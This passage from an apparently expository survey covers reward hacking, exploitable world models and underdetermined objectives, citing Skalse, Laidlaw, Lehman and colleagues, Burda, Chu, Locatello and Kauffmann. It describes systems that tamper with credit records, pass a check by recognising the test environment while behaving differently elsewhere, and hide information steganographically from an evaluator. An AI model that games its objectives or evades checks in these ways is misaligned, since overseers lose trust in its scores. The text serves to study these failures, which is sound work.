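If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. The proxy may still score two policies equally when one is better. This definition is stricter than the test in the previous section, which compared only the best intended solution with the best unintended one, because a single pair of mediocre policies in the wrong order makes the rewards hackable. Skalse and colleagues chose the stricter definition because nobody can predict which policies a search will pass through or where it will stop.

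"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates its definition of hackable rewards with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the robot earns 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the rewards are unhackable, because no combination of rooms scores higher than a more valuable one. If it earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, the rewards are hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2.

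A small change in what the owner values can make a reward hackable. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every room it cleans, and the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner. This reward is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the reward becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 and is worth 3.

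The proxies in these examples are safe because the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. If the robot that earns nothing for the kitchen can also act at random, the rewards become hackable, because a worse policy can score higher than a better one. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5 and doing nothing else has an average score of 0.5 and an average worth of 0.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1.

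Skalse and colleagues proved that, on any set of policies that contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. A reward is trivial if every policy in the set earns the same under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order. A set is open if, for each policy in it, it also contains every policy with close enough action probabilities. The shorter version in the paper's abstract, that two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, leaves out equivalent rewards.

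A diagram shows why the theorem holds. Each policy is a dot, with its true value on the horizontal axis and its proxy value on the vertical axis. The rewards are hackable if one dot lies below and to the right of another. It is easy to place three dots so that this doesn't happen. If policies A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0 and proxy values of 2, 0 and 0, then B lies directly to the right of C, and A lies above and to the right of both.

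Suppose each policy in an open set is a dot whose horizontal position is its expected score on one reward and whose vertical position is its expected score on the other. Each score is a weighted sum of how often the policy performs each action in each state, with the reward for that action as the weight. Both rewards use the same visit counts with different weights. Because the counts vary freely within an open set, the dots either fill a small patch or all lie on one straight line. Any patch or downward-sloping line contains a dot below and to the right of another, which means the two rewards disagree about which of those policies is better. If the line slopes upwards, the rewards rank the policies identically, and if it is horizontal or vertical, one of the rewards is trivial because it gives every policy the same score.

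The theorem applies even if we consider only policies that come close to the best possible proxy score, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, because each of these sets contains an open set. The problem is therefore not limited to policies that no competent search would produce, such as ones that act almost at random.

When the set of policies is finite, a proxy reward can be unhackable, meaning that a policy that scores higher on the proxy never scores lower on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues stated that for any true reward, and any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line.

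Two policies always lie on a line, so they are the simplest exception to the original statement. Suppose a robot can only clean the attic or leave it dirty, and the owner wants it clean. Every proxy is either equivalent to the true reward, if it scores cleaning higher, hackable, if it scores cleaning lower, or trivial, if it scores both the same.

With three policies that are not on a line, a reward can tie some policies without tying them all or reversing any comparison. If we gradually change the true reward into its exact opposite, every comparison between policies must eventually reverse, and the first to do so must pass through a tie. The reward at that point differs from the true reward only in what it ties. The new condition ensures that some route to the opposite reward avoids tying all the policies at once.

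This exception has limited practical use. It guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but finding one this way requires the true reward, and a designer who could write down the true reward would not need a proxy. Also, many neural networks choose actions by assigning them probabilities, which training changes by small amounts, and the theorem about open sets covers this situation.

### When the model of the world is wrong

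Search can also go wrong when the reward is perfect. Many systems train or plan inside a world model, a learned program that predicts the result of each action, because trying things in the real world is slow and expensive. If the predictions are wrong, a policy can collect a lot of reward in the model but very little in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure in the same way as hackability. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another and the real environment ranks them in the opposite order. The main theorem also matches the one for hackability. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the real environment does, or either the model or the environment gives every policy the same value.

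The proof needed a different method, because a policy's value is not a weighted sum of the model's probabilities. At each policy, the model and reality each have a direction of steepest improvement. If these directions differ, even slightly, some small change to the policy raises its value in the model and lowers its value in reality. The policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. If the directions agree throughout an open set, the model's ranking of policies matches the real one everywhere. The same argument gives a second proof of the theorem on hackable rewards.

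Limiting the search to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that an unexploitable model can rank them differently from reality. A counterexample has two states, an equal chance of starting in either, and one rewarded action in each. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one of the states. These policies rank in the same order whatever the model predicts about movement between the states, so no unexploitable model can rank them differently from reality.

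This is weaker than it sounds, because exploitation cannot happen in the counterexample, where every model gives the right ranking. The counterexample shows only that conditions which guarantee a safe but imperfect reward do not guarantee a safe but imperfect model. Whether any simple conditions would guarantee such a model is an open question.

A designer who can accept small mistakes can rule out larger ones by limiting how far ahead the model plans. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities it assigns to the outcomes of any single action. Let ε be the largest reversal the designer will tolerate. In a larger reversal, the model scores one policy higher by more than ε when the other is actually better by more than ε. This cannot happen if the policy's horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead at which rewards still count, is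 below √(ε/δ). With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this allows 10 steps, and a more exact formula allows 11. Planning ten times as far ahead, to 100 steps, requires reducing δ by a factor of a hundred, to 0.0001.

### Proxies that work under normal conditions

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It gives equal weight to a good policy with a low proxy score and a bad policy with a high one, although a search for high scores is unlikely to find the first kind. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not solve climate change in the process. They also note that hackable rewards do not always lead to hacking, and that designers have usually been able to avoid it in practice.

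In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) think this strictness makes the definition unhelpful, since almost every proxy fails it. A designer usually imagines some normal range of behaviour and picks a measure that correlates with the aim within that range. The paper therefore defines a proxy relative to a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must have a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. It is hackable if a policy that is optimal for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

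The definition excludes some cases that are hardly reward hacking. Rewarding a system for the exact opposite of what the designer wanted would produce terrible results, but such a reward was never a reasonable proxy. The definition also excludes mediocre results that still improve on the base policy. A result counts as hacking only if it is worse than the base policy, which means the designer would have done better not to optimise at all.

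Laidlaw and colleagues' main example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The designer wants shorter commutes and uses average speed as the proxy. In normal driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when they optimised average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps to the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, which raised the average, while the cars on the ramps could wait indefinitely.

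Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp and stay there, so the correlation under normal driving contained no information about what would happen if they did. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem that limits the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

Each gain is the difference in reward between the new policy and the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies spend their time. It is 0 if they behave identically. If the new policy keeps only behavior that takes up half of the base policy's time, in the same proportions, D is 1. If it keeps only a fifth, D is 4.

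Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy improves the proxy by one standard deviation. With D = 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With D = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the theorem no longer rules out a drop in true reward. If the new policy does something that the base policy never does, the theorem gives no guarantee, however high the proxy score.

A designer can therefore limit how far the search moves by subtracting a penalty for distance from the base policy. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already includes such a penalty, which usually compares how likely the trained and original models are to give each response. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that in tasks with many steps, comparing the situations the policies reach is better, because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, one policy gave only slightly less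 insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

They tested this in five environments. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimised freely | Proxy with a chi-squared penalty | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
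| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimisation without the penalty ended below the base policy every time, and the penalised version ended above it. But in the pandemic simulation, the penalised policy achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried several penalty strengths and the table shows the best one, which a designer could not identify in this way without the true reward. Their "true" reward for the language model was itself a larger and more robust reward model, and they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

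The method also needs information that the proxy does not contain. Someone has to supply a base policy that behaves acceptably, and the right penalty strength depends on r, which cannot be calculated without some measurements of the true reward. A penalty for unusual behaviour also applies to inventions as much as to exploits. It would count against a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which was valuable because players would hardly ever have made it.

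### A rule that took credit for other rules

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University left a program called Eurisko running in his office each night and read the results in the morning. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how the program started with concepts that Lenat supplied, altered and combined them, and kept the results that were most useful and interesting by standards in its code. Each concept was a record whose entries included Worth, a number up to 1,000, and My Creator, the name of whoever or whatever had made the concept. The heuristics, or rules of thumb, that guided the search were records of the same kind, so the program could rate and alter them too.

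The search made real discoveries. After about 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko designed a fleet of 96 ships for the war game Traveller, most of them slow and heavily armoured. Most human players built about 20 lightly armoured ships with large guns. Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in the 1981 national championship and won easily. He gave himself about 60% of the credit, partly because he had noticed flaws in some design rules that Eurisko would have taken a very long time to correct.

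During another run, Lenat noticed that the Worth of a new heuristic kept rising, which suggested that it was especially valuable, but it turned out to do nothing useful. It looked for the new concepts with the highest Worth and wrote its own name in their My Creator entries. The aim was to find rules that lead to good concepts, but the objective in effect rewarded any heuristic listed as the creator of a good concept, and changing that entry was easier than creating one.

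The heuristic tampered with the records from which the program assigned credit. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Eurisko's design let it alter much of itself. Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that he stored even the program's control procedure as concepts so that the program could improve it, but that its attempts always resulted in bugs.

Lenat found the false heuristic because its score was unusually high. A real breakthrough would also have scored high, so he could tell the difference only by reading what the heuristic did.

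### Creatures that fell over and organisms that played dead

Lehman and colleagues describe many searches in which a program calculated the fitness of each candidate and people looked at the results only later. In these four, the thing that gave the exploit away was not part of the objective:

| Objective | Aim | Solution found | How people noticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output that matches target files | A repaired program | A program that deleted the target files, after which the test gave it and its rivals perfect scores | Perfect scores appeared suddenly, and inspection showed that the programs were still broken |
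| Low mechanical stress while stopping an aircraft | A safe landing on a carrier | Forces so large that the simulator's numbers rolled over to zero | Nearly perfect solutions appeared far too early for such a hard problem |
| Low energy in a physical model of carbon | A new stable structure | Every atom at the same point | Physicists saw that it was impossible |
| Good alignment of simulated seismic waves | The real layout of underground rock | Chaotic piles of many-sided rocks | An expert looked at the layouts |

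The aircraft and carbon searches exploited faulty simulations of physics, much as a policy can exploit a learned world model. After the physicists corrected their carbon model, the search found a solution that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

Peter Krcah's attempts to evolve jumping creatures show how a replacement objective can fail too. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced some creatures that jumped about 7 cm, but also tall towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then measured the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest, so that being tall would no longer be enough.

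The scores of some creatures improved nearly tenfold, and from the scores alone the new objective appeared to have worked. Krcah saw the reason for the improvement only when he watched the creatures. They had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and at the start they kicked the foot of the pole away and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The score depended on the height of the block that had started lowest, which was the foot, so the creatures scored as though they had jumped.

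In an experiment by Charles Ofria, digital organisms evolved to pass a check he had added to stop them from getting faster at copying themselves. He was studying how they cope with high mutation rates. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise again.

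Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise these inputs and stop copying, so they passed the test and copied faster everywhere else. After he changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment, the organisms evolved to use the tricks that sped up their copying only some of the time. An organism that used them half of the time had an even chance of passing the test and could then use them in the normal environment. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each family line, in the environment where the organisms lived, and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

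Ofria had added a second condition for survival, that an organism not copy itself quickly in the test, as a proxy for not copying itself quickly at all. Mutants that were slow in the test and fast elsewhere met this condition and left more offspring, without understanding the test or meaning to deceive anyone. Ofria noticed because he was also measuring copying speed outside the test.

These stories cannot show how often exploits occur, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprises and then chose from 90 submissions. The collection also contains only exploits that somebody noticed. The jumping creatures were obvious on video, and a layperson could see that a pile of atoms at one point is wrong, but an exploit that looked like a plausible answer could have been published as a success.

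### Agents that watched television

Curiosity-driven agents went wrong in a way that researchers had predicted. Like the shaping rewards for the Lego arm, a curiosity reward helps when random actions almost never succeed. The agent learns to predict what it will see after each action, and its prediction error becomes the reward. Designers use this reward to encourage exploration, on the assumption that the agent makes its biggest errors in unfamiliar places.

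In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments. The agents did well in many of them. One version scored more points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, although it was never rewarded for points. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, patterns of broken bricks are harder to predict than the full wall at the start, so the agent kept playing to see more of them. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits such games because their designers arrange them to lead players towards new things.

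The weakness is that some things stay unpredictable however much an agent learns. Surprise can be measured as −log p, where p is the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. After some practice, the agent may predict the view along a corridor with a probability of 0.99, which makes the surprise about 0.01. If a television shows one of 30 pictures at random, even a perfect predictor can give each picture only a probability of 1/30, so the surprise stays at about 3.4 every time the channel changes.

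To test this, Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze of nine rooms and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Without the television, agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal usually learned to reach it every time. Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it. The television greatly slowed the curious agents, although some still learned to reach the goal after long training. The researchers could measure the slowdown because the maze had a goal separate from curiosity. They had not seen the problem in the ordinary games, so it depends on the environment having a source of noise the agent can use.

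*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward and soon afterwards suggested rewarding errors that shrink over time. A later method ignored whatever the agent could not affect, so the agent was no longer drawn to a television that changed by itself, but the method failed when the agent could change the television with a remote control.

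*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) offers another remedy for this "couch-potato" behaviour. The agent earns a bonus only when it sees something many steps away from everything in its memory. A new channel is always one step away, so changing channels earns little. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls the problem a long-standing challenge and returns to rewarding progress in learning, which is close to Schmidhuber's second idea. All of these rewards are proxies for useful exploration, and each remedy came from someone who had seen an earlier proxy fail or imagined how it would.

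### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN learns to turn images of one kind into images of another without matched pairs of examples. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, F, turned photographs into maps, and another, G, turned maps into photographs. Two more networks assessed whether the results looked like real maps and photographs, so no person had to check them.

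Looking real is not enough, because F could produce a convincing map of somewhere else. The objective therefore also included a cycle-consistency loss. If F turns a photograph x into a map, and G turns that map back into a photograph, the result should be close to x, and the same should hold in the other direction:

loss = ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here y is a map, and the vertical bars measure the difference between two images. The designers wanted the map to show the place in the photograph, with roads and parks where the photograph has them, and they used good reconstruction as a proxy for this.

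Chu and colleagues noticed that the reconstructions included details that the maps did not appear to contain. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the same area as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in exactly the same places when G turned the map back into a photograph. When the researchers increased the contrast in the apparently plain parts of the map, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern that real maps did not have. F had stored details of the photograph in variations too small for people to see, and G had learned to reconstruct the photograph from them.

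Further tests supported this explanation. Random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint for a viewer to notice, damaged the reconstruction almost as badly as much stronger noise did. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which affected the visible map more than the fine pattern, had little effect. The researchers also edited a tree into a photograph in two different places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G produced a photograph with both trees.

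This objective was misspecified in the sense defined earlier. The same map can correspond to a huge number of photographs with different roof colours or tree positions. An ordinary map does not contain those details, so no network could recover them from it, and some reconstruction error is unavoidable. Hiding a copy of the details in the map reduces that error. Longer training made the problem worse because both networks were trained to reduce the same loss and G became increasingly sensitive to small signals in the map.

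The maps still looked realistic, which might have been enough for someone who needed only a plausible map. But the good reconstructions misled anyone who took them as evidence that the networks had learned how maps relate to places. There was also a security risk, because an attacker could make G produce almost any chosen photograph by adding an invisible pattern to almost any map. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map image an extra channel for the missing details, so that F would no longer have to hide them in the visible part.

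## Objectives that several different solutions satisfy equally well

An objective underdetermines the solution when several solutions satisfy it equally well. A search can then reach the best possible score and still miss the designer's aim, and searching longer doesn't help because there is no higher score to find. CycleGAN's case was different because hiding photographs in its maps lowered the loss, whereas here the unintended solution scores no better than the intended one. Underdetermination is common in unsupervised learning because there are no labels to distinguish one solution from another.

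### Two good ways to group the same letters

Suppose an archive has 400 letters, and a program gives each letter two numbers. The first is 0 for English and 10 for French, and the second is 0 for business and 10 for family matters. There are 100 letters of each of the four kinds. If k-means sorts them into two groups, the sum of squared distances, J, depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | J |
| --- | --- |
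| English and French | 10,000 |
| Business and family | 10,000 |
| English business with French family, and the rest | 20,000 |

An archivist who needs to hire a translator wants the letters grouped by language, and a historian of family life wants them grouped by topic. Both groupings have the lowest possible J, so the starting centres determine which one k-means returns. If it starts from two English letters, one about business and one about family, it groups by topic. If it starts from two business letters in different languages, it groups by language.

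Adding letters would not break the tie as long as the four kinds stayed equally common, but changing the scale would. If the topic numbers were 0 and 20, J would be 40,000 for the language grouping and still 10,000 for the topic grouping. A perfect search would then return the historian's groups, so the archivist's objective would be misspecified.

### Kleinberg's theorem

J is only one formula, and someone might hope that a better method could find the correct groups in any data. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that use only the distances between points, and proposed three conditions that such a method should meet:

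- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number, as when converting metres to feet, leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible grouping of the points, some set of distances leads the method to return it.
- Consistency: if no distance within a group grows and no distance between groups shrinks, the groups stay the same.

He proved that no method meets all three. By richness, the method puts every point in its own group for some set of distances D, and puts all the points in one group for another set E. We can multiply the distances in E until each is larger than the corresponding distance in D. By scale invariance, the method still returns one group. But every distance in D is between groups, and the enlarged distances are all greater, so by consistency the method must also put every point in its own group, which is a contradiction.

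Methods that fail only one condition are easy to find. For example, one method repeatedly joins the two nearest groups. If it stops when two groups are left, it can never return three groups, so it fails richness. If it stops when the nearest groups are more than 10 metres apart, it fails scale invariance.

The main reply to the theorem is that consistency is too strict a condition. Suppose four shops stand along a road at 0, 40, 80 and 120 metres, and a method treats them as one group. If the shops move to 0, 1, 40 and 41 metres, every distance shrinks, so under consistency the method must keep them in one group. Most people would now see two pairs. Shai Ben-David and Margareta Ackerman proposed applying the conditions to a score for groupings instead of to the method. Moving the shops must not lower the score of the old grouping, but the score of the two pairs may rise above it. With this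 change, the conditions no longer contradict each other.

Such a score still can't be used to choose between the archivist's grouping and the historian's. When plotted, the four kinds of letters form the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 90 degrees swaps the language grouping with the topic grouping without changing the pattern of distances, so any score that depends only on the distances must rate the two equally. This argument needs none of Kleinberg's conditions, and it is a better reason than his theorem to think that data alone cannot determine which grouping a user wants.

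### Hidden factors

A similar symmetry causes problems for a more ambitious kind of unsupervised learning. A photograph of a chair depends on factors such as the chair's colour, its angle and the lighting. Researchers have tried to train networks on unlabelled images to produce a "disentangled" representation, in which a separate number represents each factor.

Take images of rectangles that differ only in width and height. Let w and h be the width and height, measured from their averages in suitable units, and suppose that they are independent and each follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now rotate these two factors by 45 degrees:

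a = (w + h)/√2 and b = (w − h)/√2

Here a measures the overall size of the rectangle, and b measures how wide it is compared with its height. The probability density of w and h is

(1/2π) × exp(−(w² + h²)/2).

Multiplying out the brackets shows that a² + b² = w² + h², so a and b have the same joint density as w and h. They are therefore also independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

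Suppose one program draws rectangles with a random width w and height h. A second program picks random values of a and b, converts them to a width and a height, and draws the result. Both programs produce the same rectangles equally often, so no number of images could show which program drew them. But raising a by 1 adds about 0.71 to both the width and the height, so a network that has learned a and b combines the factors that the first program kept separate.

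Both pairs of factors are valid. A frame maker needs width and height, while a gallery planning a wall may care more about size and shape.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem extends beyond the normal distribution. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one and the distribution stays the same. One way is to stretch each factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotate the result, and then reverse the stretching. Suppose width and height are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. A width of 0.5 and a height of 0.9 become 0 and 1.28 on the normal scale, 0.91 and −0.91 after the rotation, and 0.82 and 0.18 after the stretching is reversed.

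Any method that uses only the images must give the same result whichever set of factors produced them, so it is wrong about at least one set. Locatello and colleagues do not conclude that disentanglement is hopeless. Real images may have a structure that a suitable inductive bias would match. The theorem shows that disentanglement requires such a match, and that the objective and the images alone can't provide it.

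They then tested whether existing methods had biases that separated the factors in practice. They trained six methods, each with six settings, on seven data sets, using 50 random seeds for every combination, for a total of 12,600 models. Each method trains one network to compress an image into ten numbers and another to rebuild the image from them, with a term in the loss meant to keep the factors apart. The data sets contained images of simple shapes, cars and toys. The researchers knew the true factors behind these images, so they could measure disentanglement, and they used six different measures.

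On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed explained the rest. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

A user without labels would need some other way to find the good models. Quantities that require no labels, such as the error in rebuilding the images, had no clear relationship with disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tried picking the setting that had scored best elsewhere, and counted how often the resulting model was at least as good as one picked at random:

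| Where the setting had scored best | At least as good as a random pick |
| --- | --- |
| Same data set and same measure, different seed | 80.7% |
| Same data set, different measure | 62.6% |
| Different data set, same measure | 59.3% |
| Different data set and different measure | 54.9% |

The last figure is barely better than a coin toss, and a user who has found a good setting still does not know which seed to keep. Locatello and colleagues fixed the settings in advance, so other settings might have done better. The results fit the theorem but do not show that it explains them, since some runs may have optimised their objectives less well than others.

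### Assumptions that identify the factors

A designer can rule out some of the alternatives by assuming more about how the data arose. Researchers knew before the study that a method called independent component analysis can recover independent factors from a linear mixture, up to their order and scale, if at most one factor is normally distributed. Suppose width and height are spread evenly, so that the possible rectangles fill a square on a chart. Rotating the square by 45 degrees produces a diamond, whose far left and right corners each allow only one value of the vertical coordinate. The new coordinates are therefore not independent, and the method can reject them. With normally distributed factors, the chart is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation, so the method cannot identify the original coordinates.

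The order of the data in time can also help identify the factors, even when they are normally distributed. Suppose a video shows a rectangle whose width and height vary independently with equal variance, but the width changes slowly and the height quickly. The correlation between one frame and the next is 0.9 for width and 0.1 for height. Width in one frame has no correlation with height in the next, but the correlation between size (width plus height) in one frame and shape (width minus height) in the next is (0.9 − 0.1)/2, or 0.4. A program that looks for factors with no such correlation will therefore choose width and height over size and shape.

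Another way is to give the program pairs of rectangle images and tell it that each pair has one factor in common. The program can then look for a number that stays the same within each pair. It finds w if the paired rectangles have equal width, and a if they have equal size. Whoever chooses the pairs therefore decides which factors the program finds, without labelling any image.

Locatello and colleagues recommended research on time, grouping and interaction as ways around their theorem. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved a fairly general result about when the original factors in a nonlinear mixture can be recovered, apart from their order and some simple transformations. A second quantity, such as the time or a class label, must also be observed. The factors must be independent given its value, and their distributions must change enough as it varies. All these results depend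 on an assumption about the world that the designer supplies. If that assumption is false, the program may return the wrong factors without any sign that they are wrong.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Many programs start from a representation that another network has learned from unlabelled data. If that network learned an unsuitable feature, every program that uses the representation may have the same weakness.

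Researchers call this kind of solution a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early 20th-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. As *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to slight, unintentional changes in his handler's posture and expression. As long as the handler knew the answers, a horse that read these cues would have scored as well as one that could calculate.

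In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects in models that learn from images. They released the study as a preprint, and according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of them work, it later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The preprint describes a program for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that used representations from PubMedCLIP, a model that had learned to match medical images with their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues count PubMedCLIP as unsupervised because nobody had labelled those images for the disease.

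To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, the researchers combined two collections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images without COVID-19, and a more varied collection from GitHub had 342 images with COVID-19 and 193 without. They then trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. Its accuracy was 88.6%, with the two classes weighted equally. It classified all the NIH test images correctly, but its accuracy on the GitHub images was only 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub images without the disease.

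To find the cause, Kauffmann and colleagues calculated how much each pair of image regions contributed to the similarity of two X-rays. PubMedCLIP represented two COVID-19 images as similar largely because both had text printed on them. Relying on text served the model's objective, since text is useful for matching images with captions. Both patients did have COVID-19, so checking the answer alone would not have revealed the problem.

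The 40% error rate comes from only 25 test images, ten of which the classifier got wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. The labelled data may also have contributed to the errors, along with the unsupervised model. All the positive training examples came from GitHub and most of the negative ones from the NIH, so the classifier could reduce its training error by detecting where an image came from.

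The researchers found similar effects in general image models. Like PubMedCLIP, a model called CLIP learns to match images with text. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to give similar representations to altered versions of the same photograph, including different crops. If an angler is holding a fish in the middle of the picture, the angler appears in most of the crops, and a model can match them without representing the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish 8 kinds of truck or 16 kinds of fish, then tested them on images where the irrelevant feature no longer helped:

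| Model and task | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on test images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, trucks, with a logo added to every image | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| BarlowTwins, trucks, with a logo added to every image | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| SimCLR, fish, only images with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins, fish, only images with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Model trained with labels, fish, only images with people | 86.2% | 84.2% |

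BarlowTwins was unaffected by the logos that caused errors in CLIP, but it had more trouble with the people in the images. The different training objectives evidently led the models to rely on different features, which supports the researchers' view that these faults come more from the learning method than from the data.

### A defect detector that needed poor images

Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects. It stores images of faultless products, measures how far a new image is from the nearest of them, and reports a defect if that distance is above a threshold. On five kinds of product, including bottles and toothbrushes, it missed only 4% of the defects.

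A program shrank the images before they reached the detector, using a crude method that left fine, grainy noise. When the researchers replaced it with a program that smoothed the noise away, the images improved, but the detector then missed 26% of the defects.

The noise had contributed to every distance. Suppose a defect adds 8 to the distance and noise adds 4. A faultless product then scores 4 and a defective one scores 12, so thresholds of 6 and 10 work equally well in tests on the old images. Without the noise, the defective product scores 8, which a threshold of 6 still catches but a threshold of 10 misses.

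Once the researchers knew the causes, they could repair the models. The detector's score on a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms had fallen from 0.92 with the old resizing to 0.80 with the new one. Blurring each image first raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.93. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text raised its accuracy on the trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%. Both repairs depended on a person first looking at the analysis and recognising that printed text and image noise were irrelevant.

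*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) measured how often detectors find defects by relying on the wrong parts of an image. It compared the regions that most influenced each detector with the regions people had marked as defective. On toothbrushes, one detector scored 96.4 out of 100 for finding defects but only about 20 for relying on the defective regions. Another identified a bottle with a large contamination at its centre from tiny details around the rim. The researchers traced these faults to the structure of the detectors, which more data would not change. Combining several kinds of detector helped, because their weaknesses differed.

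### Searching for what a language model knows

In these examples, people could see what was wrong once they knew where to look. Researchers also want to use language models to answer questions that people cannot check. A model may have information about the right answer and still give a wrong one, for instance because it learned to imitate text that contains common mistakes.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the right answers in a model's activations, the numbers its network computes while processing text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A small program called a probe reads the activations for each statement and gives a probability that the statement is true.

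Nobody tells the probe which statements are true. Burns and colleagues instead used the fact that exactly one statement in each pair must be. Let p⁺ be the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" statement and p⁻ the probability that it gives to the "no" statement. The loss for one question is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is lowest when the two probabilities add up to 1. That term alone would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to 0. If p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

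The two statements also differ in their last word, and the probe could detect that difference without any information about truth. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average activations of the "yes" statements from the activations of each "yes" statement, and does the same for the "no" statements with their own average.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after an adjustment that balanced the two options, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with the correct answers reached 83.7%. When the researchers added misleading text by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

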